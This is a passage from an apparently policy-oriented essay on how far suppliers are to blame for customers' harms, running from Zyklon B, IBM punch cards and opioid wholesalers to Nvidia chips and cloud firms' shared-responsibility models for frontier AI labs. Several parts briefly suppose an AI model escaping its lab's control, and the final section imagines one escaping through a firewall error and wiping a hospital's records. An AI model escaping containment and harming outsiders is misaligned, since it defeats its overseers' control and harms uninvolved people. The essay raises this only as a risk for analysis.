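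The appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison, which the supreme court cut by six months because the case had taken so long. The appeal judges also wanted to deter other traders, and warned that without "increased vigilance", anyone dealing in weapons or their raw materials could become involved in the most serious crimes.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, also hid what they were selling. Between 1982 and 1984 they sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that could make much quieter submarine propellers than the Soviets had made before. Barry (2026), in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, reports that when the scandal broke in 1987, congressional estimates of the cost of restoring the US Navy's advantage ran as high as $30 billion. That figure may overstate the harm the sale did, because the Soviets were already working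 on quieter submarines, and an American spy, John Walker, had told them how easily the US Navy could hear the old ones.

There was never much doubt that the sellers knew the export was prohibited. Western countries had agreed not to export such machines, and Toshiba Machine described them in its paperwork as a simpler model that it was allowed to sell. A Japanese court fined the company and gave two of its executives suspended sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company resigned, and Congress banned imports for three years from the firms responsible.

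The wrong was breaking an agreement among allies and lying about it. Nobody had to show that the machines had helped to kill anyone, or even that the Soviet navy was wrong to want quiet submarines. Of the past cases, this one most resembles chip smuggling, but it is a poorer guide to Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which Jensen Huang defends in public. Barry, who invests in defence technology, still sees a connection. He argues that export controls have always depended on executives telling the government what their products could do in the wrong hands, and that Huang declined to do so in his interview with Patel. This complaint is about candour, so it would apply even if every sale were legal.

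### Punch cards, passbooks and police networks

Some suppliers not only deliver goods but also learn what the customer is trying to do and help it succeed, roughly as Nvidia's engineers do for the AI labs. Three companies that did this for governments, or that critics accuse of it, fared much better in court than the chemical traders.

IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, leased machines that read and sorted punched cards. Each hole in a card recorded a fact about a person, such as occupation or religion. Because Dehomag still owned the machines, it also serviced them, and it designed and printed cards for each customer. It processed Prussia's census for the new Nazi government in 1933. Germany's 1939 census, which also used punch cards, asked people whether their grandparents were Jewish. The SS later used punch cards to manage the labour of some of its prisoners.

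In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's American managers knowingly helped automate the persecution and that the technology sped up the killing. He compared the Netherlands, where punch cards were well established and about three-quarters of the Jews died, with France, where they weren't and about a quarter died. IBM replied that the Nazi authorities had taken control of Dehomag before and during the war.

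Historians mostly accepted that Dehomag had done this business but doubted it mattered as much as Black claimed. The Dutch had excellent population registers on paper, a harsher occupation regime and few places to hide, any of which could help explain the difference from France. In Poland and the Soviet Union, where most victims lived, the killers relied on ghettos, local informers and handwritten lists. Richard Bernstein, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, thought Black had not shown that IBM bore any unique or decisive responsibility.

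Black's critics disputed how much difference the machines made, but much of the moral case against IBM doesn't depend on that. Newspaper readers in the 1930s knew that Germany was persecuting its Jews. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1937 and returned it only in 1940. The gas chambers didn't exist in 1933, but Watson could have known even then that a racist government was counting people by religion. No court ever ruled on IBM's conduct. Survivors withdrew an American lawsuit in 2001 so as not to delay payments from a German compensation fund, and Switzerland's highest court decided in 2006 that a Roma group had filed its claim too late.

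Polaroid, the American instant-camera company, sold a system that took a photograph and produced an identity card in about a minute. In 1970 two of its employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using Polaroid products for its passbooks, which black South Africans had to carry and the police used to control where they lived and worked. Hunter and Williams organised protests and called for a boycott. Polaroid sent a group of employees to South Africa to investigate. In January 1971 it said it would stop selling to the South African government but would keep selling to everyone else there through its local distributor, and would press for better pay for the distributor's black workers.

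In November 1977 *The Boston Globe* reported that the distributor had been secretly selling to the government throughout the ban, and Polaroid then ended its business in the country. Polaroid had relied on a reseller to carry out its end-use policy, though the reseller made money by breaking it. The passbooks remained in use for almost a decade after Polaroid left. The affair never went to trial, but employees and customers judged the company. Microsoft employees also campaigned for years against the company's Israeli military contracts before it cut off one military unit in 2025.

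Cisco, which makes networking equipment, faced the most serious accusation of the three. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued it in 2011 over the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, they alleged that Cisco had designed and marketed technology for the system with the aim of enabling the persecution of Falun Gong, and that police had used personal information from the system's databases in torturing some of them. They also alleged that John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, had discussed the Golden Shield's aims with Chinese officials, according to Human Rights in China's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*. Cisco has long denied customising its products for repression.

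The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco knew about the wrongdoing and shaped its product to help, but this lawsuit won't settle whether it did. A district court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three on 23 June 2026. The majority held that courts can't create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the plaintiffs had relied on, and that a separate law on torture victims doesn't cover those who aid and abet, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026).

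The ruling concerned who may sue, so it doesn't clear Cisco of anything. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", according to WSOC-TV. It left redress to politicians and international bodies, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* found inadequate. (Its author had joined a brief on the plaintiffs' side.) Because of the ruling, foreign victims of abuses by an American chip or cloud company's customers have lost their main route into American courts. Any legal duties for these suppliers abroad will probably have to come from Congress.

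### The opioid wholesalers

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, deliver medicines from manufacturers to American pharmacies. For years they delivered vast numbers of opioid painkillers, which are legal on prescription and highly addictive. The city of Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding county sued the three companies in 2017. According to the appeals court's *Order Certifying Question* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that the wholesalers kept shipping opioids in quantities that they "knew or should have known" exceeded any legitimate market.

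The wholesalers had no special plan for Huntington and didn't alter the pills. They sold to licensed pharmacies, most of which were filling real prescriptions. But unlike Tesch, the wholesalers had a legal duty to look for suspicious orders. The Controlled Substances Act requires them to run a system that checks each order for unusual size, frequency or departure from the normal pattern. They must report a suspicious order to the authorities and not ship it unless they have investigated it, as the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025) explains.

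The companies won at trial in 2022, when a federal judge who had heard 70 witnesses ruled that they had acted in good faith. He held that their duty was only to spot pharmacies that were in effect fronts for illegal dealing. On 28 October 2025 an appeals court threw out that judgment. It said that the law contains no such limit, and that West Virginia's law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by the whole community, can apply to harm from a legal sale. The case went back to the trial judge, so no court has yet found the wholesalers liable in it. A proposed $2.5 billion plan to repair the damage is at stake. In 2022 the companies had separately agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of similar claims across the country, without admitting wrongdoing.

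AmerisourceBergen said after the ruling that wholesalers walk "a legal and ethical tightrope" between getting medicine to patients and preventing its diversion, according to Legal Newsline. A wholesaler can't see who is behind each prescription, and if it cuts off a pharmacy too readily, it leaves people in pain, including cancer patients. This difficulty is a reason to be careful about which orders to stop, but it doesn't excuse failing to check them.

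### What the judgments turned on

| Supplier and product | What it knew | Adapted to the wrong? | After warnings | Who judged it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch: Zyklon B | Of the killing from 1942, by ex-employees' account | No, but allegedly offered training | Kept supplying | British military court: hanged |
| IG Farben executives: Zyklon B | No proof that they knew | No | No proof of a warning | Nuremberg tribunal: acquitted on this charge |
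| Peters of Degesch: Zyklon B | Told of the killing in 1943 | Not shown | Kept supplying | German courts: convictions, then acquittal |
| Van Anraat: thiodiglycol | Of the mustard gas, at least from 1986 | No | Kept supplying after others stopped | Dutch courts: 16½ years in prison |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg: milling machines | That the export was forbidden | Suited to submarine propellers | Disguised the sale | Japanese court and US Congress: fine, suspended sentences, import ban |
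| IBM and Dehomag: punch-card machines | Of the persecution; of the murders, disputed | Yes, cards designed for each customer | Kept supplying in the 1930s | Historians: divided; no court ruling |
| Polaroid: identity-card system and film | Of the use in passbooks, from 1970 | Made for identity cards in general | Stopped state sales in 1971, but its distributor didn't | Employees and public: boycott |
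| Cisco: police network | Of the persecution, allegedly | Yes, allegedly | Unresolved | US Supreme Court: case ended without a trial |
| Wholesalers: opioids | Disputed; had a duty to check orders | No | Allegedly kept filling suspicious orders | US courts: still open; large settlements elsewhere |

In the criminal cases, what the supplier knew mattered most. That knowledge usually came from a bookkeeper, a business partner or a telex, and hardly ever from the product itself. As a result, a supplier that avoids learning anything is fairly safe from a criminal court. Congress addressed this problem for opioids by requiring wholesalers to check their orders. In West Virginia, an unusually large order is enough by itself to oblige the wholesaler to find out more, whereas volume proved little at Nuremberg because the judges were asking whether particular men knew about a secret.

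Whether suppliers tailored their products to customers had little to do with how they were punished. Tesch and van Anraat sold standard products and received the harshest sentences, while IBM and Cisco, the companies most closely associated with custom work, never faced a trial. This is partly due to legal deadlines and limits on jurisdiction. Still, custom work seems to matter chiefly as evidence of knowledge, since it is hard to design a system for a customer without learning what the customer wants it for. Nvidia could hardly deny knowing what the labs are building, but knowing that a lab is training a powerful model is very different from knowing that somebody is gassing prisoners.

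Suppliers who knew how their products were being used were judged more harshly if they kept supplying them. Van Anraat's judges held his continued sales against him, and Polaroid's 1971 ban would look much better if the company had checked that its distributor was obeying it. Peters's case shows that a supplier who knows and continues may still not be convicted.

The biggest obstacle to applying these cases to frontier AI, as with the rules for arms sales, is that in most of them the customer intended the harm. The SS meant to murder people, Iraq meant to gas them, and South Africa meant to control where black people lived. Their suppliers could therefore know about a plan, whereas suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic can know only about a risk, because nobody at those companies plans a catastrophe. Dutch law comes closest to covering this situation, because it treats someone who knowingly accepts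 a reasonable chance of a result as having intended it. But van Anraat's judges applied that standard to the chance that somebody else would deliberately commit a war crime. The older cases are therefore a much better guide to situations where an adversary gets hold of chips than to sales to a lawful lab.

The opioid case is the closest to supplying a frontier AI lab, because the goods and customers were lawful and the harm, which hardly anyone wanted, spread across a whole community. Some doctors and pharmacists were criminals, but the wholesalers' duty applies to every order, whether or not the pharmacy is proven to be criminal. One difference is that the deaths in Huntington had already happened, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast that many informed people reject. Another is that a wholesaler can compare a pharmacy's order with what a town of that size could reasonably need. Every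 frontier training run is unusually large, and nobody has worked out how much compute a lab can legitimately need, so a cloud firm that copied the wholesalers' system would have to flag all of its biggest customers or look for something other than size.

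## Selling goods whose uses are mostly benign

The opioid wholesalers could fairly say that most of the pharmacies they supplied were filling real prescriptions. Chip and cloud companies have an even stronger defence of this kind, because very little of what people do with AI chips hurts anyone. The defence works for most goods. A shop that sells a thousand kitchen knives isn't to blame if one of them is used in a stabbing.

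A general-purpose good, such as steel or electricity, has so many uses that the seller can infer almost nothing from the good itself about what the buyer will do with it. A dual-use good has a civilian use and a harmful use that people can identify in advance. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in textiles and in making mustard gas. A weapon component, such as a missile's guidance unit, has hardly any use outside the weapon.

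AI chips belong to the first two groups at once. They can do any arithmetic, and governments restrict exports of the best ones because of what an army could do with them. Jensen Huang has described their purpose more narrowly, telling Patel that Nvidia's systems turn electrons into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. By that description, a data-center chip is general-purpose in the way a printing press is, because it does one job but its output can be about anything.

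### The seller's argument

The defence can be set out in four steps:

1. Most uses of AI chips are good.
2. The seller can't tell the good buyers from the bad ones.
3. Refusing to sell would destroy the benefits along with the harm.
4. So selling is permissible, and any misuse is the user's fault.

Huang relied on the claim about good uses when he told the Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs. In October 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). But he said Nvidia would talk to the customer first, and would go only so far in judging what other companies did with its "general-purpose" technology. Huang therefore accepts most of the argument but not quite all of its conclusion,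 since he thinks some buyers would deserve to be cut off.

Jensen Huang has offered better evidence of good uses than the figure of a billion owners. Barchart's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Warns Investors That the AI Market Is Bigger* reports that, at a Washington think tank, he called ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok "four of the one and a half million AI models in the world" and said that others deal with genes, proteins and the laws of physics. This is a good reason to think that AI is useful, but it is weak evidence of where the chips go, because those four models need far more chips than an ordinary model does. Counting owners is no better, since nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers.

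Most of what the labs' own chips do is probably harmless, since people mainly ask chatbots for help with things like homework, emails and code. But that is a defence only when the good and bad uses are separate. With misuse they are, since the hospital and the fraudster are different customers. In a loss of control, however, the model that might escape is the same one that helps with homework, so a single training run produces both the benefit and the danger.

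The claim that a seller can't sort its buyers is true of a shop selling graphics cards, but much less true of Nvidia's larger sales. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that stricter vetting left more than half of its previous customers there without clearance to buy. Nvidia can therefore try to sort its buyers, though the list doesn't prove that it can do so accurately, since some of the excluded customers may have been honest. The labs are well known, so suppliers have no trouble identifying them.

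The claim about destroying the benefits considers only selling to everyone or selling to no one, but a seller can also refuse one buyer, supply less, or set conditions. In 2020 a start-up that sold drones capable of carrying weapons asked a group of ethicists to help it write terms of sale that would ensure responsible use. *Ethical Safeguards for Sales of Weaponizable Technology in advance* describes the framework they produced, which includes objective measures of the risk of misuse. If a drone company can write such terms, so can a chip company, though enforcing them is harder.

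Even if all the premises were true and the user were at fault, that wouldn't clear the seller, because one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. A man who commits a murder is fully to blame for it, and the friend who knowingly lent him the gun may be too. And if a model escapes the control of a lab that was trying to contain it, there may be no misuser to blame.

### Harm that the seller foresees but doesn't want

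The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In a standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, while another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people think that only the first pilot does wrong.

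The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version of the doctrine with four conditions. The act must be good, or at least neutral, in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. And there must be a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the bad effect.

Nvidia meets the first three conditions fairly easily when it sells to a lab. Making and selling processors is harmless in itself, and a catastrophe would ruin Nvidia's plans, not serve them. (A cloud firm that took a share of a hacking gang's ransoms would fail the third condition, because the harm to the victims would be how it got paid.)

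The remaining condition is proportion, which Huang's remarks about good intentions and good uses don't settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor may give morphine for pain while foreseeing that it could hasten death, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose, even if he foresees the death without intending it. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful ways of getting the same good. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. For a seller, that could mean paying for checks and losing some sales.

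Some critics of the doctrine deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Others doubt that people can identify intentions fairly. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it, so someone who already dislikes Nvidia may be too quick to think that it doesn't care who gets hurt. But even if these objections are right, we still have to ask about proportion, because anyone who ignores intentions and judges by consequences has to weigh the same benefits and harms.

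A chip seller's case is more complicated because the seller helps someone else to act, whereas the pilots drop the bombs themselves. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, therefore combines double effect with material cooperation, an old idea from Catholic ethics about helping with a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. Such help can be legitimate, but it needs a stronger justification the worse the wrong is and the more the help contributes to it.

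### A gaming card and a cluster

When most sales do no harm but a few could contribute to a catastrophe, it is hard to judge how much caution is proportionate. The average harm per sale can easily mislead.

Suppose a chip company sells 10 million gaming cards in a year, one per customer, and 20 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Fraudsters buy 100 of the cards, or one in 100,000. Three of the clusters go to frontier labs, and the other 17 go to weather services, drug companies and cloud providers with thousands of small customers. One of the three labs is careless, and its cluster is the only one that could lead to a catastrophe.

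| What the company counts | Total | Harmful or dangerous | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000,020 | 101 | 99.999% |
| Chips | 12,000,000 | 100,100 | 99.2% |
| Clusters | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Clusters sold to frontier labs | 3 | 1 | 67% |

All four percentages are correct. A spokesman would probably quote the top one, which describes the business as a whole. The bottom one is the relevant figure for a manager deciding whether to sign a contract with a lab, because she already knows the buyer is a lab. If she also knows something about that lab's safety record, even the bottom figure needs updating.

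A home graphics card and an AI cluster are the same kind of good, and they may even share a chip design. They differ in who buys them, in what quantity, for what likely use and in how the chips are configured. The chips in a cluster exchange data fast enough to work together on one enormous problem, which 100,000 cards in separate homes can't do.

Suppose a fraudster with a gaming card does $50,000 of damage. Before the company knows anything about a buyer, the expected harm from one card is 50 cents. If checking each buyer costs $20, the company should sell the cards without checking buyers.

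Suppose also that each lab's cluster brings the world $8 billion in benefits, after costs, but that the careless lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from its cluster is $10 billion. Selling to all three labs gives $24 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, so the world comes out $14 billion ahead, which is much better than a ban. Selling only to the two careful labs leaves it $16 billion ahead. The company could spend $100 million finding out which lab was careless and the world would still be better off. (This assumes that the investigation gets the right answer and that the careless lab can't buy its chips elsewhere.)

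So even if the seller is right that selling to everyone is better than selling to no one, that may not justify every sale.

The example depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of an accident is below 1 in 1,250, the careless lab's cluster does more good than harm on these numbers, and the company should supply all three. In September, Huang said there was a "0% chance" of AI destroying the world by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*). If the true figure is zero, almost any benefit is enough to justify a sale. But Huang's estimate stops at 2030, before Oracle's 15-year lease at Abilene ends.

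Adding up dollars also ignores who benefits and who is harmed. Most of the $8 billion would go to the lab, its investors and its users, while the accident could harm people who had never used AI. A patient can accept the risk of a dangerous operation for herself, but she can't accept such a risk for her whole town. This is a reason to require that the benefits exceed the harms by more than a narrow margin.

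### When a general good stops being neutral

A seller can defend a sale on the grounds that most uses of its goods are benign if it knows nothing that sets that sale apart. Four factors can remove this defense by giving the seller more information about the likely use, by making its own contribution larger, or both.

A large order rules out most of the harmless uses that a gaming card might have, since nobody buys 100,000 AI chips to play games. Checking the buyer also costs little compared with the price of such an order. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials have investigated, had reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a Senate letter described in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). A seller receiving orders that large can't treat the buyer as an anonymous customer,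 though the size of the purchases doesn't show that Megaspeed did anything wrong.

Tailoring also matters, because a company that adapts its product to a customer's plans has to learn something about those plans and makes them easier to carry out. How much it matters depends on what the seller adapts the product for. Making a chip run cooler helps every customer, while rewriting software so that one lab can train a larger model helps that lab carry out a particular plan.

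Continuing engineering support matters for a different reason. A shop's involvement ends when the customer leaves, but a supplier whose engineers visit the customer every week keeps learning about the customer's work and helping with it. The supplier also has repeated chances to stop, so it can't say that it had already made its decision when the danger became clear.

The last marker, a known purpose, is the most important. If a customer tells a shopkeeper that he wants a gaming card to defraud pensioners, the shopkeeper should refuse to sell him even one. No other marker is enough by itself to rule out a single sale. The first three matter mostly because they make it hard for a supplier not to know what the customer is doing, though tailoring and support also add to the help the supplier gives.

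A sale can have all four markers and still be excellent. A national weather service might order 100,000 chips, have the supplier adapt them for simulating storms and keep the supplier's engineers on site, and the sale could save thousands of lives. The markers mean only that the supplier has to justify that sale on its own facts.

### Chips, cloud contracts and buildings

Nvidia's sales to the big labs are very different from its sales of gaming cards. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, about twelve times the power now available to the computers at Abilene. It also said that Anthropic would start with one gigawatt. The purpose of these sales is also public. Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" in a post congratulating OpenAI on Astra, quoted in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*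 (Duprey, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nvidia's engineers also improve the labs' software, so three of the markers are plainly present. Tailoring is less clear-cut because Nvidia sells the same chips to many other customers, but its engineers' work for a particular lab counts as some tailoring.

Cloud contracts vary much more. A student who rents eight chips for an afternoon is much like the buyer of a gaming card, and it would be absurd for Amazon to investigate her plans. A lab that reserves most of a site for years is at the opposite extreme. Every cloud firm provides continuing support in a sense, because it keeps the machines running, but this matters little when thousands of customers get the same service automatically. It matters more at Abilene, where Oracle runs a site for a customer whose purpose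 it knows. A sensible cloud firm would therefore treat the student and the lab differently, even though both rent the same chips.

Purpose-built data centers are an awkward case because they provide very general goods (land, power and cooling) for a specific purpose. Crusoe built the Abilene site for AI chips and knew that OpenAI would use them, so it knows the purpose without seeing any of the computations. But it tailored the building to AI in general, so another lab or a big drug company could use it, and Crusoe doesn't help write the software. Crusoe therefore has to justify its role to some extent, but less than Nvidia or Oracle.

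In all of these cases, the buyer's known purpose is to build frontier AI. That purpose alone doesn't rule out the sale, though a plan to pass the chips to a hostile army would.

### What caution would cost

Refusing a sale can also do harm. If a lab's next model would have helped to find a cure for a disease, the patients who die waiting for it matter as much as the victims of an accident. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. The invented example accounts for such losses by giving each cluster $8 billion in benefits. But a benefit counts fully only if it depends on that cluster. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays doesn't need 100,000 chips, so refusing to sell them to a careless lab would do the hospital little harm.

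A more serious worry is that sellers would be acting on guesses. If a tiny chance of an enormous loss were enough to forbid a sale, a supplier could refuse almost anyone, including a university studying viruses or a company designing new drugs. Letting Nvidia decide which labs are safe enough to exist would also give an unelected company a great deal of power. Google could cite safety as a pretext for holding back a rival that rents its chips. Huang's remark that "We don't run other people's companies" is self-serving, but it is also reasonable for a dominant supplier to say.

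A supplier can avoid most of this danger by asking for stronger evidence before it takes more drastic steps. Asking a lab how it tests its models takes almost no effort, so a large order for a known purpose is reason enough to ask. Cutting off the lab could ruin it, so that should require specific evidence about the lab or its model, not just a general feeling that AI is dangerous. Huang's plan to talk to a customer first fits this approach, although he didn't say what he would regard as unsafe.

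Suppliers can also spend money on reducing the danger. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia is giving British AI safety research $250 million worth of time on advanced computers over five years. At its latest rate of sales, Nvidia takes in that much in about five hours. The research may well help, but such a gift doesn't make it acceptable to supply a lab that the seller has reason to think is reckless.

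## Cloud firms as neutral utilities and the shared-responsibility model

Suppliers can also defend themselves by comparing their business to a utility, an argument that doesn't depend on how many of their customers' projects are harmless. People don't blame the power company when a burglar charges his drill at home. The company supplies every house on the street and would break the law if it cut off the ones it had doubts about. Huang used this defence when he compared chips to electricity. It suits cloud firms better than chipmakers because a cloud firm, like a power company, runs large plants and bills customers for their metered use.

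### What carriers get for serving everyone

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone who pays. English judges held centuries ago that ferrymen and carters couldn't turn customers away without good reason or charge them unreasonable prices, and American law later applied the same duty to railways and telephone companies. Public utilities, such as water and electricity companies, have a similar duty to serve. They usually have a local monopoly, and a public commission approves their prices.

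In return, they mostly aren't legally liable for what customers do. In the early 1970s a man in New York State rented equipment from the telephone company and used it to play callers a recording that defamed a bishop. The bishop complained to the company, which left the line connected. New York's highest court ruled in 1974 that the company wasn't liable.

The bargain is fair because companies are normally blamed only for what they choose to do. American railways would rather not carry chlorine, which is poisonous, but as common carriers they have to. When Union Pacific tried in 2009 to stop carrying it on some long routes, the federal regulator refused to allow it. If one of its tank cars leaks, the railway may have to pay for the damage, particularly if its track was in bad repair. But it would be unreasonable to criticise the railway for accepting the cargo, since the government required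 it to.

Carriers and utilities are still responsible for dangers they can see in their own service. A gas company doesn't ask how its customers use the gas, but it has to shut off the supply once it learns of a leak in a customer's kitchen.

### Whether clouds qualify

A cloud firm could claim the same freedom from blame as a utility only if it accepted every customer, on terms that a public body supervises, and had no stake in what those customers do.

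Clouds look open to everyone, since anyone with a credit card can rent a machine from Amazon in minutes. But the customer also agrees to an acceptable-use policy, which is a list of forbidden activities. Amazon's covers crime, encouraging violence and breaking into other people's computers. Microsoft's terms also restrict uses in which a failure of its service could kill someone. (That would cover a medical device that stops because the cloud went down. It wouldn't cover an AI model that kills people while the cloud is working perfectly.)

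In January 2021 Amazon used its policy against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, which ran on Amazon's machines. Over several weeks Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. After a mob stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Amazon said that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts, and suspended its service on the night of 10 January. Parler sued, arguing that Twitter, another Amazon customer, carried similar posts and that the contract entitled Parler to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules. Parler was offline for about a month before a smaller company agreed to host it.

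A common carrier could not have dropped Parler so easily. Amazon chooses which customers to keep, so it can't defend keeping one by saying that it had no choice. When it dropped Parler, Amazon accused the company of failing to control what happened on its service, not of planning violence. That makes the Parler case more similar to a lab losing control of a model than most other cases in which a supplier has cut off a customer.

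Cloud firms don't meet the condition about supervised terms either. No commission approves their prices or hears appeals from customers they reject, and the biggest contracts are private deals. The European Union's Data Act makes switching clouds easier, but it doesn't require any cloud firm to accept a customer.

The hyperscalers fail the remaining condition most clearly, because they own shares in some of the labs they serve and also compete with them. Google has Gemini, and Microsoft set up a team in November 2025 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). A neocloud comes closer to neutrality, but it is hardly serving the general public if one or two labs provide most of its revenue.

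American law already gives cloud firms much of a common carrier's protection from liability without the duty to serve everyone. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields companies from lawsuits over posts they host for other people, and also lets them remove posts. It is unclear whether that protection would cover a customer's AI agent, which takes actions as well as publishing content.

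### The case for neutrality anyway

In 2017 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, stopped serving a neo-Nazi site called *The Daily Stormer*. Its head, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and that nobody should have that power. Hardly anyone missed the site, but Prince was right to worry about how he had made the decision.

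The best argument for neutral clouds is that the alternative gives a few executives arbitrary power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world market for cloud services. If they are free to refuse customers on their own judgment, newspapers, political parties and AI labs depend on their goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such dependence makes people less free even if the powerful party never interferes, because they still have to keep that party happy. For example, a lab might avoid publishing research that embarrasses its cloud provider, even if no one has threatened it.

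Governments can exploit this power too. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, shortly after a call from the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who wanted the site taken down. Amazon denied acting for political reasons and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. A senator has no authority to close a website, but a request to its host might have the same effect.

This is a strong argument against letting clouds act on a whim. It is weaker against rules that a cloud publishes in advance and applies to every customer, with notice and a chance to appeal, and weaker still if a regulator writes the rules. The argument is also more convincing about speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm, than about whether a lab's agents can break out of their test environment.

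Anyone persuaded by the argument for neutrality should want Congress to make cloud firms common carriers. The firms would then have to serve every lawful lab, and complaints about reckless labs would go to Congress. Congress has not done this, so neutrality is still a business policy that cloud firms have to defend like any other.

### Who secures what

Cloud firms have a detailed account of who is responsible for what, but it is about security. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Microsoft and Google use versions of the same division, and the exact split depends on what the customer rents.

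A company moving its payroll system to the cloud could rent bare machines, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the cloud firm then secures the building, the physical network and the host machines. The company secures the operating system it installs, the payroll program and the data.

If the company rents a platform instead, the cloud firm also manages the operating system, and the company supplies its own program. If it subscribes to finished payroll software, the cloud firm runs the program too. The company still decides who may log in and what data goes into the system, and Microsoft says the customer is always responsible for both.

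For AI, Microsoft adds three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the machines that run it, and the filters that block harmful requests and answers. The application layer is the program built around the model, and the usage layer is what people do with it. A company that subscribes to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gets Microsoft's filters and mainly has to manage its own staff and data. If a company builds its own model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and the company secures its models, data and applications, according to Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust*.

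Amazon sorts its customers into five "scopes". In scope 1, an employee uses a public chatbot. In scope 3, a company builds a customer-service bot on top of somebody else's model, such as Claude, and in scope 4 it also retrains that model on its own data. Scope 5 is for customers who train a model from scratch. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* tells them, "You own every aspect of the model," and gives the example of a model that produces slow-motion video. AWS's earlier introduction to the scopes, *Securing generative AI*, gives the example of a model trained on one industry's data. A model like GPT-6 Astra would also be in scope 5.

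Google divides responsibility in a similar way. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) lists what Google does for each type of protection and what the customer should consider doing. For example, Google removes harmful and sensitive material from Gemini's training data. Customers who train their own models have to clean their own data, though Google sells tools that help. Google Cloud also expects customers who use its model-building platform to monitor their applications for security incidents and obey the laws that apply to their use.

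In all three versions, the cloud firm does the least for customers with the most ambitious projects. An office that uses Copilot to summarise meetings gets a model that Microsoft has fitted with safety filters, while a lab training a frontier model on rented machines gets a secure building and working hardware. This arrangement makes sense as a way to give each task to whoever controls the software, but much less sense as a way to put the most safeguards around the most dangerous work.

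### A training run under this division

Suppose a lab rents 50,000 chips as bare infrastructure for three months and uses them to train and test a model that can write and run its own programs. The three companies' documents would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Part of the run | Whose job |
|---|---|
| Guards, power, cooling and repairs | Cloud |
| Software that hosts the rented machines | Cloud |
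| Operating system on those machines, with its updates | Lab |
| Firewall settings, which limit what the machines can reach | Lab, using the cloud's firewall |
| Staff accounts and passwords | Lab |
| Checking that the training data is lawful and nobody has tampered with it | Lab |
| Keeping thieves away from the finished model | Lab, though the cloud guards the disks |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Lab |
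| Watching what the model does during tests | Lab |
| Warning outsiders if the model attacks them | Not allocated |
| Compensating those outsiders | Not allocated |

Suppose a lab's AI model escapes through a mistake in the firewall settings and wipes a hospital's records. If the cloud provider and the lab argue about whose mistake it was, they can use the division of responsibility to determine the answer. The hospital gets nothing from that division because it never signed the contract. Google Cloud asks customers to report incidents to Google "as necessary", so Google might hear about the attack before the hospital does.

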